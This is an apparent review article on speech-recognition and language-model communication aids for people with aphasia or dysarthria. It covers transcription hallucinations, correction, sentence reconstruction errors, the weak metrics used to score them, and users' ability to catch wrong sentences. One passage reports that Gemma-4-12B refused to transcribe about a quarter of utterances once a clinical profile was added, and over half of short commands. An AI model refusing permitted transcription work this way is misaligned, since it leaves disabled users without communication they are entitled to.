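*HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading recognisers from mid-2025, four from the Whisper family and three from Nvidia. Annotators listened to 3,611 clips from company earnings calls and marked every transcribed word that had no counterpart in the audio. Each recogniser hallucinated on between 21% and 44% of the clips. The researchers chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed, so these percentages are far higher than a user would normally see. None of the clips came from a study of impaired speech.

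The invented words were often ordinary, with "thank you", "okay" and "yes" among the most common. A stray "yes" hardly matters in an earnings call, but in a communication aid it could answer a question that the person was still thinking about.

Software can't yet detect these errors reliably. The best detector that Barański and colleagues tried found 59% of the hallucinated transcripts from one Whisper model, but 46% of the transcripts it flagged were not hallucinated. Word error rate was also a poor indicator, because some transcripts that were almost entirely correct contained hallucinations.

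In *Assessing the use of automatic speech recognition and large language models*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) transcribed TalkBank recordings with five sizes of Whisper and had 23 small language models summarise the transcripts. They chose models small enough to run on a phone or tablet, which would keep private conversations off a company's servers. In five of the seven aphasia collections, the summaries were significantly worse for people with aphasia than for controls. In one collection, the summaries were better for people with aphasia, apparently because the controls' transcripts were much longer.

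One automatic transcript of a speaker with aphasia contained a Korean news presenter's sign-off that the speaker never said and a long run of "It's, It's". The summary made from it scored 0.13 for overlap with summaries of the human transcript. After the researchers deleted both errors, the score rose to 0.27, close to the 0.31 of a typical control. This is a single example from one of the smaller Whisper models, but it shows how recognition errors can affect the language model's output. A larger model on a remote server would probably make fewer errors but be somewhat less private.

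### Dysarthria and clinical profiles

Someone with dysarthria alone generally says the words they mean, so an accurate transcript may be all they need. Current systems come close to providing one for mild dysarthria. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) reports average error rates between about 1% and 8% for eight systems, with GPT-4o the most accurate. For moderate dysarthria, most of the systems had error rates between 18% and 25%.

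A therapist usually knows a good deal about how a client speaks and could pass this on to speech recognition software. In *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026) tested whether that helps. Their recordings came from the Speech Accessibility Project, a collection of speech from 959 people with Parkinson's disease, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or stroke.

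The study tested ten audio-language models, which accept sound and written instructions together, on 11,218 utterances. The first prompt contained only an instruction to transcribe the speech. Later versions added the diagnosis, and then a clinical profile with ratings of features such as imprecise consonants or a breathy voice.

The extra information did not help. Of the ten models, four barely changed and five got worse, one of them by 20 percentage points. The tenth model's error rate fell from 50% to 16%, but only because the more structured prompt stopped it from describing the recording instead of transcribing it, as it had often done with the plain prompt.

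On two models, the team also replaced the profile with one from a speaker with a different condition. The models performed about as well with the wrong profile as with the right one, and unrelated text of the same length reduced performance almost as much. The models were evidently reacting to the extra text regardless of what it said about the speaker.

One model, Gemma-4-12B, refused to transcribe about 24% of the utterances when the prompt included a clinical profile, up from 2.4% without one. Such refusals would be especially frustrating in a communication aid. The model often mistook the person's words for a request to itself and replied that it could not comply. It refused 52% of short commands of the kind people give to digital assistants.

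Further training (fine-tuning) on dysarthric speech worked far better. It cut the word error rate of one model, Voxtral-Small, from 13.9% to 6.7% on speakers who were not in its training data. The error rate of a smaller model, Gemma-4-E2B, fell from 30% to 20%. Adding the clinical profile to the prompt after this training made no significant difference overall.

The profile lowered the error rate on the hardest utterances by 12 points on one model and 9 on the other, but slightly raised it on the easy ones. An aid could in principle use the profile only for hard utterances, but the researchers identified these by checking the transcripts against reference transcripts, which an aid would not have in real use. None of the signals they tried that would be available in real use identified hard utterances well enough.

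Samples of a person's speech may help a model more than a description of it. Moure and colleagues cite a system based on Gemini 2.5 Flash that had an error rate of about 5% after receiving a few recordings of the same speaker. It was tested on a different dataset, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

The 11,218 utterances included none from stroke survivors, because no stroke survivor had a complete clinical profile. Two-thirds of the material came from people with Parkinson's disease. The results therefore do not show how well fine-tuning would work for someone who has both dysarthria and aphasia after a stroke.

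### Correction by a second language model

Some systems pass the transcript to a language model to correct the recogniser's mistakes. This task is narrower than reconstruction because the aim is to recover the words the person actually said.

Language models without special training have had unimpressive results in correcting transcripts. *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) reports that GPT-4, when asked to make minimal changes and keep the original meaning, did not improve Whisper's transcripts on average and sometimes added hallucinations of its own. The corrections did help when the researchers discarded those that had made a transcript worse, but identifying them required a reference transcript, which is not available in a live conversation.

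*Towards Robust Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave language models the recogniser's five best guesses for each utterance from the Speech Accessibility Project. The models were supposed to keep the parts on which the guesses agreed and rewrite only the uncertain parts. The test set had 2,647 utterances, of which the recogniser had already transcribed 1,080 perfectly. The table gives results for the other 1,567.

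| Correction | Word error rate | Meaning score | Same intent as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 55.6 | 82.5% |
| Qwen2-7B, no fine-tuning | 21.7% | 55.9 | 82.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on typical speech | 24.3% | 59.9 | 83.3% |
| Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned on dysarthric speech | 18.8% | 62.9 | 85.5% |

The meaning score estimates how far the transcript logically implies the reference. The last column shows how often software inferred the same request from the transcript as from the reference.

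Fine-tuning on dysarthric speech modestly improved all three measures, so correction can recover some lost meaning. Even after the best correction in the table, the inferred intent was wrong for about one in seven of these utterances. The software that inferred the intent also makes mistakes, so this is only a rough estimate of how many people would be misunderstood.

The Llama-2 model raised the word error rate but improved the meaning score. Some of the extra errors were harmless, such as writing out a contraction in full. A developer who looked only at word error rate would have rejected the model, even though it preserved meaning better than no correction.

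The fine-tuned Qwen2 model also introduced errors into transcripts that were already perfect, amounting to 0.3% of the words across 1,080 such transcripts. The average is small, but these errors affect people whose speech had been recognised correctly. *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025) reduces such overcorrection by giving the language model the recogniser's confidence scores, so that it concentrates on the parts with low confidence.

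Confidence scores are less helpful in aphasia, because a recogniser can give a high score to a paraphasia that it has transcribed correctly. The text alone doesn't show whether a wrong word came from the speaker or the recogniser. For someone with dysarthria alone, the corrector can assume that the spoken words were the intended ones, and the gains that Zheng and colleagues measured depend on that assumption.

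## Errors in reconstructing the sentence

Reconstruction can go wrong even when every word in the transcript is right. According to AphasiaBank's annotators, one speaker meant that he or she was "doing talking better better than usual". GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, worked from a transcript with markers in place of the wrong words and produced "much better than before". The model's version describes a recovery rather than a good day, and a therapist who heard it might well record it as progress.

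### Types of wrong reconstruction

The example comes from Adikari and colleagues' study, which also lists several possible misinterpretations. The examples of reversed negation and changed feeling in the table below are from that list, and the other four are illustrations.

| Type of error | What the person meant | What the model wrote | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed negation | "I don't feel good" | "I feel good" | A nurse moves on to the next patient |
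| Wrong person or object | "Ring my brother" | "Ring my sister" | The wrong relative hears private news |
| Wrong time or number | "I took two tablets" | "I took one tablet" | A carer offers a second tablet |
| Changed strength of feeling | "I want to go to school" | "I love to go to school" | A request sounds like small talk, so nobody acts on it |
| Added detail | "I fell" | "I fell in the bathroom last night" | A false account enters the medical record |
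| Real wish replaced by a commoner one | "I want to stop the treatment" | "I want to start the treatment" | Staff give treatment the person meant to refuse |

These types overlap. Another sentence on the list, "I feel tired now", became "I feel fine now". This changes the feeling and also replaces a less common answer with a very common one, as models tend to do when they have little information.

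The harm from an error depends partly on how soon someone notices it. If the aid produces a request to call a sister instead of a brother, people notice the mistake when she answers the phone. If a nurse is wrongly told that a patient feels good, the nurse leaves, and hours may pass before anyone notices the error.

A model can also leave out part of what a speaker said. One speaker explained that talking was harder on some days, then added "so" and a word that the annotators left blank in their reference. GPT-4o's version stopped before "so", and the missing part may have been the point of the remark.

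Nobody appears to have counted how often each type of error occurs in a large sample. Adikari and colleagues report averages over their 1,982 utterances, and these depend heavily on the scoring method.

### Cosine similarity and reversed meanings

The main score was cosine similarity. Software first converts the model's sentence and the reference into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent a sentence's content. It then compares the two lists, A and B:

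similarity(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

The top line multiplies each number in A by the matching number in B and adds the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Sentences with identical embeddings score 1, and sentences with nothing in common score around 0.

Sentences with opposite meanings can have a high similarity score. Suppose, as a simplified example, that two numbers represent each sentence. The first measures how much the sentence is about someone's health, and the second is positive for good health and negative for bad. "I feel good" might be (4, 1) and "I don't feel good" might be (4, −1). Their similarity is their dot product, 4 × 4 + 1 × (−1) = 15, divided by the product of their lengths, √17 × √17 = 17, which is about 0.88. The score is high because both sentences are about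 health, and the number that measures this is much larger than the one that separates good health from bad.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers without such tidy labels, but the result can be the same. Adikari and colleagues report a similarity of 0.88 for this very pair. Their other examples show that the score can't separate harmless changes from serious ones:

| Reference | Model's sentence | Similarity | Judgement by Adikari and colleagues |
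|---|---|---|---|
| "I feel tired now" | "I feel fine now" | 0.89 | Misrepresents intent |
| "I don't feel good" | "I feel good" | 0.88 | Negation reversed |
| "He kicked the ball again" | "He hit the ball again" | 0.87 | Acceptable paraphrase |
| "I want to go to school" | "I love to go to school" | 0.86 | Ambiguity in intent |

The acceptable paraphrase scored lower than two sentences that would badly mislead a listener, so any pass mark low enough to include the paraphrase would include them too. The exact scores may be unreliable, because a pair of identical sentences in the same list scored 0.92 instead of 1.

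The study's second measure, ROUGE-L, has the same weakness. It finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both sentences, then combines the fractions of each sentence that the series covers. All three words of "I feel good" appear in order in the four-word reference, so it scores 0.86. "He hit the ball again" shares four of its five words with its reference and scores only 0.80.

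Adikari and colleagues acknowledge the problem with negation, and their remedy is to give the model earlier turns of the conversation. This may help the model choose better words, but it doesn't help the score detect a reversal in meaning.

A better measure would test whether one sentence implies the other. Zheng and colleagues used a meaning score of this kind for dysarthric speech, and they found that measures of meaning tracked performance on later tasks more closely than word error rate did. "I feel good" should score badly on such a measure because it contradicts the reference. The measure needs a reference, so it can help researchers compare models but can't check a sentence during a conversation.

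### What the 80% average means

GPT-4o's average similarity was 0.80, which Adikari and colleagues report as 80% accuracy. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 0.77. On ROUGE-L, GPT-4o averaged 76% and GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 72%.

The average score cannot be converted into a rate of misunderstanding, so it does not mean that four sentences in five were right. Every misinterpretation in the table above scored higher than the average, so a dangerous reconstruction can score well. A good one can also score badly, because the references keep the speaker's repetitions, such as "a a a a comment", and a model loses points for removing them. This makes the low average less alarming.

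The researchers also tested a simple rule-based corrector for articles, verb agreement and spelling. GPT-4o scored only about 0.05 to 0.13 higher, although such rules can hardly guess a missing noun. Much of the score probably comes from words already correct in the transcript.

Results differed by type of aphasia. The table leaves out 12 of the 180 people because their types were too rare to analyse. It includes the average Aphasia Quotient, where a lower score means more severe aphasia.

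| Type of aphasia | Average similarity | Average Aphasia Quotient |
|---|---|---|
| Conduction | 0.89 | 66.6 |
| Anomic | 0.86 | 87.6 |
| Broca's | 0.82 | 61.6 |
| Wernicke's | 0.82 | 54.3 |
| Global | 0.75 | 24.5 |

Four of these five averages are above the overall average of 0.80. The study may have averaged over people in one case and over utterances in the other.

Severity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in similarity, which had a correlation of 0.31 with the Aphasia Quotient. People with conduction aphasia had the best results even though their aphasia was, on average, considerably more severe than that of the anomic group. Adikari and colleagues point out that the conduction group made few errors whose intended word was unknown.

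The score of 0.75 for global aphasia is hard to interpret. The researchers describe accuracy as high even in severe aphasia, but a sentence with its negation reversed scores well above that. People with global aphasia may also say so little that a reference sentence is largely guesswork.

### Which speech errors caused the most trouble

Adikari and colleagues used a regression to work out which speech errors went with poorer reconstructions. They found strong evidence for four types:

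- non-words that resemble the intended word, such as "buther" for "butter";
- real words that sound like the intended word;
- words related in meaning, such as "mother" for "father";
- neologisms with no known target.

The evidence was weaker but still statistically significant for unrelated real words and for neologisms with a known target. Wrong word endings and breaks within a word had no detectable effect.

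The test statistics don't show which type of error affected the reconstruction most, because they measure how confidently the researchers can rule out chance, not how far the reconstruction strayed from the reference. Non-words had the largest statistic, at 73.9, but that test had 12 degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of separate comparisons it combined). The statistic for similar-sounding real words was 49.7, with only two degrees of freedom.

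The proposed explanation for the non-words is also doubtful. Adikari and colleagues suggest that they look like misspellings that a language model can't resolve. But by their own account, a marker had replaced the wrong words before the transcript went to the model, so "buther" should not have been in its input. The explanation may instead be that people who make many sound errors leave more gaps to fill.

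### Two therapists' ratings

Two speech and language therapists rated 40 of the reconstructions on a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

| Quality | First therapist | Second therapist | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.38 | 4.36 | 0.31 |
| Grammar | 4.36 | 3.93 | 0.33 |
| Faithfulness to meaning | 4.17 | 3.90 | 0.30 |

These ratings are good and are better evidence than the similarity scores, because a therapist would notice a reversed negation. However, both therapists gave meaning their lowest rating, and averages can hide serious failures. If 32 sentences were perfect and the other eight got the meaning completely wrong, the average would still be 4.2.

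Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0.3 means the therapists' agreement was 30% of the way from chance to perfect. If they would have agreed on half the sentences by chance, for example, they agreed on 65%. Kappa tends to be low when most ratings fall near one end of the scale, so the therapists may have disagreed mainly about whether a sentence deserved a 4 or a 5. But the low agreement on meaning is a reason not to rely on a single therapist's judgement, particularly since neither therapist was the speaker.

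### Why real use is harder

The model in this study worked from human transcripts, so its input contained no recognition errors. Adikari and colleagues say that a practical product would need fast and accurate speech recognition.

The markers gave the model even more help by showing which words were wrong and, just as usefully, which were right. *Beyond Binary* (2024) treats finding the wrong words as a separate research problem. It tests ways to find and classify paraphasias in continuous speech, whereas earlier automatic methods had worked on single-word tasks with hand-made transcripts.

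Without markers, a model can miss a wrong word or change a right one. Suppose someone gets five words in every 100 wrong, and a model finds four of them but also mistakes 5% of the correct words for errors. It would change about nine words, about five of which were already right. Even a fairly accurate model could therefore do more harm than good for someone with mild aphasia, who gets most words right.

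The markers made the task harder in one way, though, because they hid useful errors such as "buther", which is an excellent clue to "butter". A real aid could use the sound of the wrong word, unless the speech recogniser had already turned it into an ordinary word.

The interviews were also easier to interpret than much everyday conversation, because the interviewer's questions about the stroke and recovery often indicated the topic of the answer. When someone starts a conversation with a shop assistant or a neighbour, the model has no preceding question to indicate the topic.

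### Earlier tests on single words

Researchers tested whether language models could identify a single missing word before they tried to rebuild whole sentences. Salem and colleagues used 2,489 paraphasias from 332 retellings of Cinderella by 240 people. Their model, BigBird, could process an entire retelling at once, and its top five predictions included the intended word 69.5% of the time. Adikari and colleagues report 66.8%, citing an earlier version of the study.

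BigBird needed special training to do this well:

| Training material | First guess correct | Correct word in first five |
|---|---|---|
| No Cinderella retellings | 25.5% | 37.9% |
| Retellings by people without aphasia | 35.0% | 51.1% |
| Retellings by people with aphasia | 49.7% | 68.3% |
| Both | 50.7% | 69.5% |

Training the model on retellings by people with aphasia helped far more than training it on retellings by other people. Adding other people's retellings to the aphasic ones made no significant difference. This suggests that examples of aphasic speech are valuable to developers, although they might be less useful for a modern general-purpose model.

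In this test, BigBird had information that no real aid would have. Before it predicted each word, the researchers replaced every other paraphasia in the story with the correct word. Speakers often try a word several times, so the answer sometimes appeared beside the gap. The correct word was among the first five predictions 81% of the time when the speaker had gone back over a phrase, and 65% of the time otherwise.

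The model also did worse for people who needed more help. Its first guess was correct for 55.6% of the errors by people with milder aphasia and 46.3% of those by people with more severe aphasia. It was correct for 52.5% of the errors by fluent speakers and 45.0% of those by nonfluent speakers. Salem and colleagues suggest that nonfluent speakers may give the model too few content words.

A list of five guesses would be more useful than a single guess, but the intended word would be missing about three times in ten, and the user would have to read all five words to find out.

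In the later test by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4's first five guesses included the correct word 49% of the time, compared with 65% for a much smaller model they had trained for the task. On their harder version of the test, the figures fell to 44% and 54%.

Adikari and colleagues compare their 80% with the results of two earlier studies, 66.8% in Salem's and 91.6% in the other. The comparison is misleading because the earlier figures are percentages of words guessed correctly, while the 80% is an average similarity between sentences.

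The 91.6% success rate comes from a small experiment by Purohit, Upadhyaya and Holzer (2023), in *ChatGPT in Healthcare*. They told ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, that it was helping someone with aphasia who struggled to find words, then gave it 12 passages in which eight people from AphasiaBank talked around a missing word. It found the word in 11 passages, though one took a second attempt. With only 12 passages, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to almost 100%.

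Some of the passages contained strong clues. One speaker said that "they drove Cinderella to the White House", then said this was wrong, and ChatGPT suggested a castle. Another described floating above the ocean, and ChatGPT suggested parasailing. The scoring was also generous. One answer that offered "an umbrella or raincoat" counted as correct, though the user would have to choose between them.

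In the single failure, a speaker said that it was raining and "I want one of those things". ChatGPT asked what the person meant and recommended finding shelter. Asking "An umbrella?" would have been more helpful, but ChatGPT's response was arguably the safest of all, because a question does less harm than a confident sentence about the wrong object.

### Images and other context

More recent systems try to supply the missing clues from sources other than speech. Ferri-Molla, Linares-Pellicer and Izquierdo-Domenech (2026), in *Improving Aphasic Communication Using Multimodal AI Systems*, combined a speech recogniser trained on aphasic speech with a picture of what the speaker was looking at. A second model either described the picture in full or listed the objects in it. A language model, GPT-3.5 or Google's LaMDA, used this text to rewrite the transcript.

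In one example, the recogniser produced "he wants me he take his to to to school". The list of objects in the picture included a woman, a child, an umbrella and rain. The final sentence was "He wants, he takes his umbrella to school", with the missing noun taken from the picture. But the speaker may have meant that the woman wants the child to take his umbrella, in which case the system chose the right object but did not recover who wanted what.

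The researchers played recordings to 80 people and asked them which version of each utterance best matched the speaker's words and which best matched what the speaker intended to communicate.

| Version | Closest to the words | Closest to the intention |
|---|---|---|
| Human transcript | 34.3% | 12.3% |
| Speech recogniser alone | 48.0% | 10.0% |
| GPT-3.5 with list of objects | 6.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-3.5 with description | 11.6% | 13.9% |
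| LaMDA with list of objects | 0% | 19.2% |
| LaMDA with description | 0% | 10.8% |

GPT-3.5 with a list of objects was chosen most often for intention, by a clear margin, with about a third of the answers. None of the 80 respondents was the speaker, so the survey measured which sentence seemed most plausible to strangers, which favours fluent, specific sentences whether or not they are true. The respondents were also imperfect judges of the words, since more of them preferred the recogniser's output to the human transcript.

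The test also suited the method unusually well because the speakers were describing the picture that the system received, so the objects in it were bound to be relevant. A man in his kitchen may want to talk about his daughter's wedding, but a camera would capture a kettle and a table, and the model might then produce a sentence about tea.

More context did not always help. Both language models did better on intention with a short list of objects than with a full description, perhaps because the description's phrasing influenced the rewritten sentence. Similarly, when people without aphasia described films whose titles they had forgotten, Kim and colleagues found that deleting a sentence from the description improved the search about 40% of the time.

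The picture system usually took about seven seconds to respond and could take nearly ten. Ferri-Molla and colleagues consider this acceptable for an aid in which reliability matters more than speed. It would still be a long silence for a conversation partner who doesn't know the reason for the delay.

*It's Complicated* (2026), a paper on the design of AI-powered communication aids, mentions other ways to gather context, including listening to the surrounding conversation, taking suggestions from the communication partner and identifying who that partner is. It treats both the AI's wrong inferences and the user's input errors as sources of inaccuracy. To measure accuracy, it recommends asking users how well the text matches what they intended, or giving them a task, such as requesting an action, and checking whether they succeed. Either method would be more informative than measuring similarity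 to a reference written by a stranger, although people with aphasia may need help to answer questions about how well the text matches their intent.

Similar problems arise for people whose language is intact. *Multi-System Cognitive Steering for Generative Communication* (2026) concerns people with conditions such as ALS, who type very little because every keystroke takes great effort. Models frequently misinterpret their short, ambiguous messages without enough context. The risk is lower than in aphasia because these users can usually read the result and reject it.

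*Re-Sonance* (2026) describes a system for Mandarin speakers with dysarthria in which a language model corrects the transcript and fills in missing content. The model made the speech more accurate and easier to understand, and carefully written prompts reduced drift from the original meaning. Results were worse for people with more severe dysarthria. Filling in content is a questionable goal for people with dysarthria alone, because a better recogniser could recover the missing words from the recording.

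### What better models can and cannot fix

The language models in these studies are old by the standards of late 2026. The closest to a recent comparison is by Al-Tamimi and colleagues, who ran eight models on AphasiaBank utterances before building R-SPEAK. The team agreed on the best response to each utterance and used it as the reference. This is a sensible way to choose a model for a prototype, but it can't measure how often the chosen model was wrong. If all eight models misunderstood a speaker, the reference was wrong too. There seems to be no published test of today's strongest models on sentences whose meaning the speakers themselves have confirmed.

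Better models should make fewer mistakes when the necessary information is already in the transcript or the conversation. For example, a capable model should keep the "don't" in "I don't feel ___". It should also correctly reproduce a number that the speaker said clearly, or a reference to a brother whom the partner has just mentioned. Better models should also follow an instruction to add nothing that the speaker didn't say, although the small models that fit on a phone tend to do this less reliably.

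Other errors occur because the information is missing. "I feel ___ now" could end in "tired" or "fine", and if nothing else in the conversation helps, even a very capable model cannot tell which one the speaker meant. A better model can estimate the odds more accurately. It can also offer both words, ask a question or leave the gap visible, all of which are safer than choosing "fine" because it is common. Safety therefore depends largely on whether developers reward a model for admitting uncertainty or for always producing a complete sentence.

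Personal information, such as a calendar or a record of past corrections, would supply some of what is missing.

As models improve, their remaining errors could also become harder to notice. Listeners can tell that something has gone wrong when a sentence is awkward or irrelevant, but a stronger model's wrong guess is more likely to fit the conversation and sound like something the person would say.

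Wrong words spoken fluently may be the hardest errors to eliminate. If a man says he saw his mother when he means his father, even the best possible model should leave the sentence alone unless it has other information about which parent he saw. He may be the only person who could correct it.

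## Whether the speaker can catch a wrong sentence

The main safety argument for these aids is that the speaker has the final say. However often the model guesses wrong, the one person who knows the intended meaning can stop the sentence before anyone acts on it. The argument has four premises:

1. The speaker sees or hears the model's sentence and understands it.
2. The speaker can tell whether it matches what they meant.
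3. The speaker can reject it.
4. The speaker will do so while someone is waiting for an answer.

The speaker can stop a wrong sentence only if all four conditions hold. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, the speaker would stop about 66% of wrong sentences.

### Understanding the sentence

An aid usually shows its sentence as text, but 68% to 80% of people with aphasia also have impaired reading, according to *Dissociating reading and auditory comprehension in persons with aphasia* (Harrington, Kristinsson and colleagues, 2024). The study included 70 stroke survivors, eight of whom had no aphasia. In one reading test, participants chose a sentence's missing word from four options. In another, they read a command aloud and carried it out.

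The eight people without aphasia made no mistakes. The four with global aphasia scored between 0% and 50% on the sentences and between 0% and 5% on the commands. Part of the command score was for reading aloud accurately, so these four may have understood more of the commands than their scores suggest.

Playing the sentence aloud as well as showing it should help some people, because it gives them a second, partly separate chance to understand it. Listening scores explained only 26% of the variation in reading scores on the sentence test and 44% on the commands. Three participants completed written sentences better than spoken ones, and a different three did better with written commands. The sentence comparison is imperfect because participants had to say the missing word in the spoken test but could point to it in the written one.

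How well a person speaks is a poor guide to how well they read. In the study by Mao and colleagues, one man said he could hold conversations but read only some phrases. A woman who could say only a few words said she could read complete sentences.

Playback does not solve the problem for everyone. In *The Influence of Aphasia Type and Severity on Sentence Comprehension*, Gilman and LaCroix (2026) tested 64 stroke survivors and 21 people who had not had a stroke. Participants heard a sentence such as "The boy who is blue is pushing the girl" and chose between two pictures. The wrong picture either reversed who was pushing whom or gave the colour to the wrong child. The stroke survivors chose the wrong picture on about 35% of trials and the others on 14%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

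Ten of the stroke survivors had scored above the usual cut-off for aphasia. They did about as well as the control group on simple sentences but worse on "The girl who the boy is pushing is blue." Most sentences from an aid would be easier than this, so users should misunderstand fewer of them. Developers can also instruct the model to write short sentences in plain word order. But people who confuse who did what to whom will struggle to notice when a model gets it wrong.

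### Comparing it with what they meant

A person who understands the sentence must then notice that it is wrong. The nearest evidence comes from studies of whether people notice their own mistakes. In *Brain Structures and Cognitive Abilities Important for the Self-Monitoring of Speech Errors* (Mandal, Fama and colleagues, 2020), 64 people with aphasia named pictures and noticed, on average, 40% of their errors.

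That figure probably understates their awareness. The researchers counted an error as noticed only if the person commented on it or tried to correct it, so a shake of the head did not count. They also did not tell participants to look for mistakes, whereas users of an aid are asked directly whether a sentence is right.

The same people averaged 93% on a test of yes/no questions, but their scores barely correlated (0.12) with how many errors they noticed. Most scores were close to the maximum, which makes any correlation hard to detect. Even so, a therapist cannot assume from good yes/no answers alone that someone will catch a model's mistakes.

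Noticing a word with the wrong meaning was associated with good understanding of single words, while noticing a wrong sound was associated with fluency and mental control. Mandal and colleagues mention an earlier case of a woman who noticed almost all her sound errors but ignored her errors of meaning. A language model normally writes real, correctly spelled words, so nearly all the errors it leaves are errors of meaning.

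Researchers disagree about how people monitor their own speech. *Self-Monitoring in Speaking* defends the view that they do it by understanding what they hear themselves say. Wernicke's aphasia fits this view because it combines poor comprehension with poor awareness of errors. But two group studies found no correlation between comprehension and self-monitoring. A rival theory is that people detect many slips through signals from the process of producing speech. If so, they lose those signals when a model writes the sentence, and may catch fewer of the model's errors than of their own.

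Word-picture verification is closer to what an aid requires of its user. The person sees a picture, is given a name for it and decides whether the name is right. *Using word-picture verification to inform language impairment locus in chronic post-stroke aphasia* found that people with more severe aphasia were less accurate, including when the wrong name was related in meaning to the right one. They did not answer significantly more slowly, so a listener could not tell from their speed that their answers were less reliable.

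The table combines the reading study, Gilman and LaCroix's listening results and what clinicians report about awareness.

| Type of aphasia | Reading | Listening to sentences | Noticing their own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomic | Among the best scores | Better than Broca's and conduction | Not reported |
| Conduction | Among the best scores | About the same as Broca's | Usually notice and try to repair them |
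| Broca's | Among the worst scores | About the same as conduction | More aware than Wernicke's |
| Wernicke's | Better with sentences than commands | Too few people to analyse | Often unaware |
| Global | Worst scores | Nobody tested | Not reported |

The reading study included only three people with Wernicke's aphasia, and the listening study included only six with conduction aphasia. Reading scores also varied widely within most types of aphasia, so a therapist would have to test each person. Severity seems to be a more reliable guide than type. *Evaluation of reliability and validity of the Serbian Aphasia Screening Test* found that reading comprehension fell with each increase in severity, from mild to very severe aphasia.

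### Saying no

Researchers often require participants to give reliable yes/no answers, but the standard can be low. *Self-Perception of Physical Function Contributes to Participation in Cognitively- and Physically-Demanding Activities* screened candidates by reading them a three-sentence story twice and then asking four yes/no questions. Three right answers were enough to qualify, a score that someone guessing every answer would reach 31% of the time. The rule made sense for a study that aimed to include as many people as possible and checked doubtful cases further, but it would be far too weak to show that someone can safely approve a message about medication.

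Saying "yes" can also be a symptom. *Barely Able to Speak, Can't Stop Echoing* describes two people with progressive supranuclear palsy, a degenerative brain disease, who automatically repeated what others said to them. When asked "Are you tired?", one of them answered "Yes, I'm not tired!" This condition is rare, but software that listened only for "yes" would have recorded that the person was tired, even though they went on to say they were not.

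Others understand the sentence but say yes anyway, like the man who agrees once he has given up on being understood. Some people also find it physically hard to reject a sentence. Strokes that cause aphasia often weaken the right hand, and two of the people Mao and colleagues interviewed described this problem. That weakness might make a small "reject" button on a phone hard to press.

### While someone is waiting

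Rejecting a sentence usually means starting again. *What is Functional Communication?* reports that misunderstandings can take longer to repair when one speaker has aphasia, and that repair more often depends on both people. A 76-year-old woman in the study by Mao and colleagues said it was "very embarrassing to keep people waiting". Another participant said that at a family birthday nobody would stop to help her find a better word, and the conversation would move on.

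Under these conditions, a person may knowingly approve a sentence that is only roughly right. This is often reasonable, since a slightly wrong remark about a football match may be better than silence. It becomes dangerous when the person, out of habit or fatigue, does the same with a sentence about a dose or a symptom.

### How many wrong sentences get through

The share of approved sentences that are wrong depends heavily on how many errors the speaker catches. As an invented example, suppose a model produces 1,000 sentences, of which 150 are wrong, and the speaker mistakenly rejects 5% of the 850 right ones, approving about 808. If the speaker catches 80% of the wrong sentences, 30 are still approved, and 3.6% of all approved sentences are wrong. If the speaker catches only 40%, 90 are approved, and the share rises to 10%.

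In general:

share of approved sentences that are wrong = e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

Here e is the model's error rate, c is the share of wrong sentences the speaker catches, and f is the share of right sentences the speaker rejects. In the last two rows of the table, e is doubled.

| Wrong sentences per 1,000 | Share caught | Wrong sentences approved | Right sentences approved | Share of approved sentences that are wrong |
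|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 80% | 30 | 808 | 3.6% |
| 150 | 40% | 90 | 808 | 10% |
| 300 | 80% | 60 | 665 | 8.3% |
| 300 | 40% | 180 | 665 | 21% |

Severe aphasia tends to move a person from the top row towards the bottom one. The model makes more mistakes because it has fewer clues about what the person means, and the person misses more of them because the same brain damage often impairs reading and listening. From the top row to the bottom, the number of wrong sentences doubles and the share the person misses triples, so an approved sentence is about six times as likely to be wrong.

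Counting approvals would hide this problem. With 150 wrong sentences among the 1,000, the better checker approves about 838 sentences and the worse one about 898. A developer who measured success by the approval rate would conclude that the aid works better for the person who misses more errors. If someone approved sentences at random, 15% of the approved sentences would still be wrong.

How often speakers really catch a wrong sentence from a language-model aid is unknown. Adikari and colleagues worked from archived transcripts, so they couldn't ask the speakers whether the sentences were right. The 40% in the example matches the average rate at which people noticed their own naming errors, but that is a different task from checking a sentence the aid wrote.

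Extra checks can also do harm. If they confused the speaker into rejecting 30% of correct sentences instead of 5%, the speaker would lose 255 correct sentences out of 1,000 sentences in total. That could make the aid useless for someone who already struggles to say anything.

### Four prototypes

Mao and colleagues worked with 11 people with aphasia. They first interviewed seven by video, using storyboards to explain what AI might do for them. They then built four prototypes and tried them with eight people, including four from the interviews, in two one-hour sessions on consecutive days.

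- *Picture check.* The user spoke or typed a note, and an image generator drew it. If the user accepted the picture, the note stayed as it was. If not, the software offered three other words or phrases with pictures.
- *Sentences from keywords.* The user chose to make a request, ask a question or state a fact, then entered two to four keywords. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote three sentences, and the software could read them aloud.
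- *Sentence check.* The software highlighted misspelled, incomplete or out-of-place words and suggested three replacements for each.
- *Diary.* A chatbot asked about an event and turned the answers into a summary that the user could share later.

The picture check caught one error when a woman said "Sunday" and the software drew an ice-cream sundae. Playback could not have revealed the mistake, because the two words sound the same. The woman said that without the picture she would not have realised such a misunderstanding could happen. She found the extra steps tiring but necessary.

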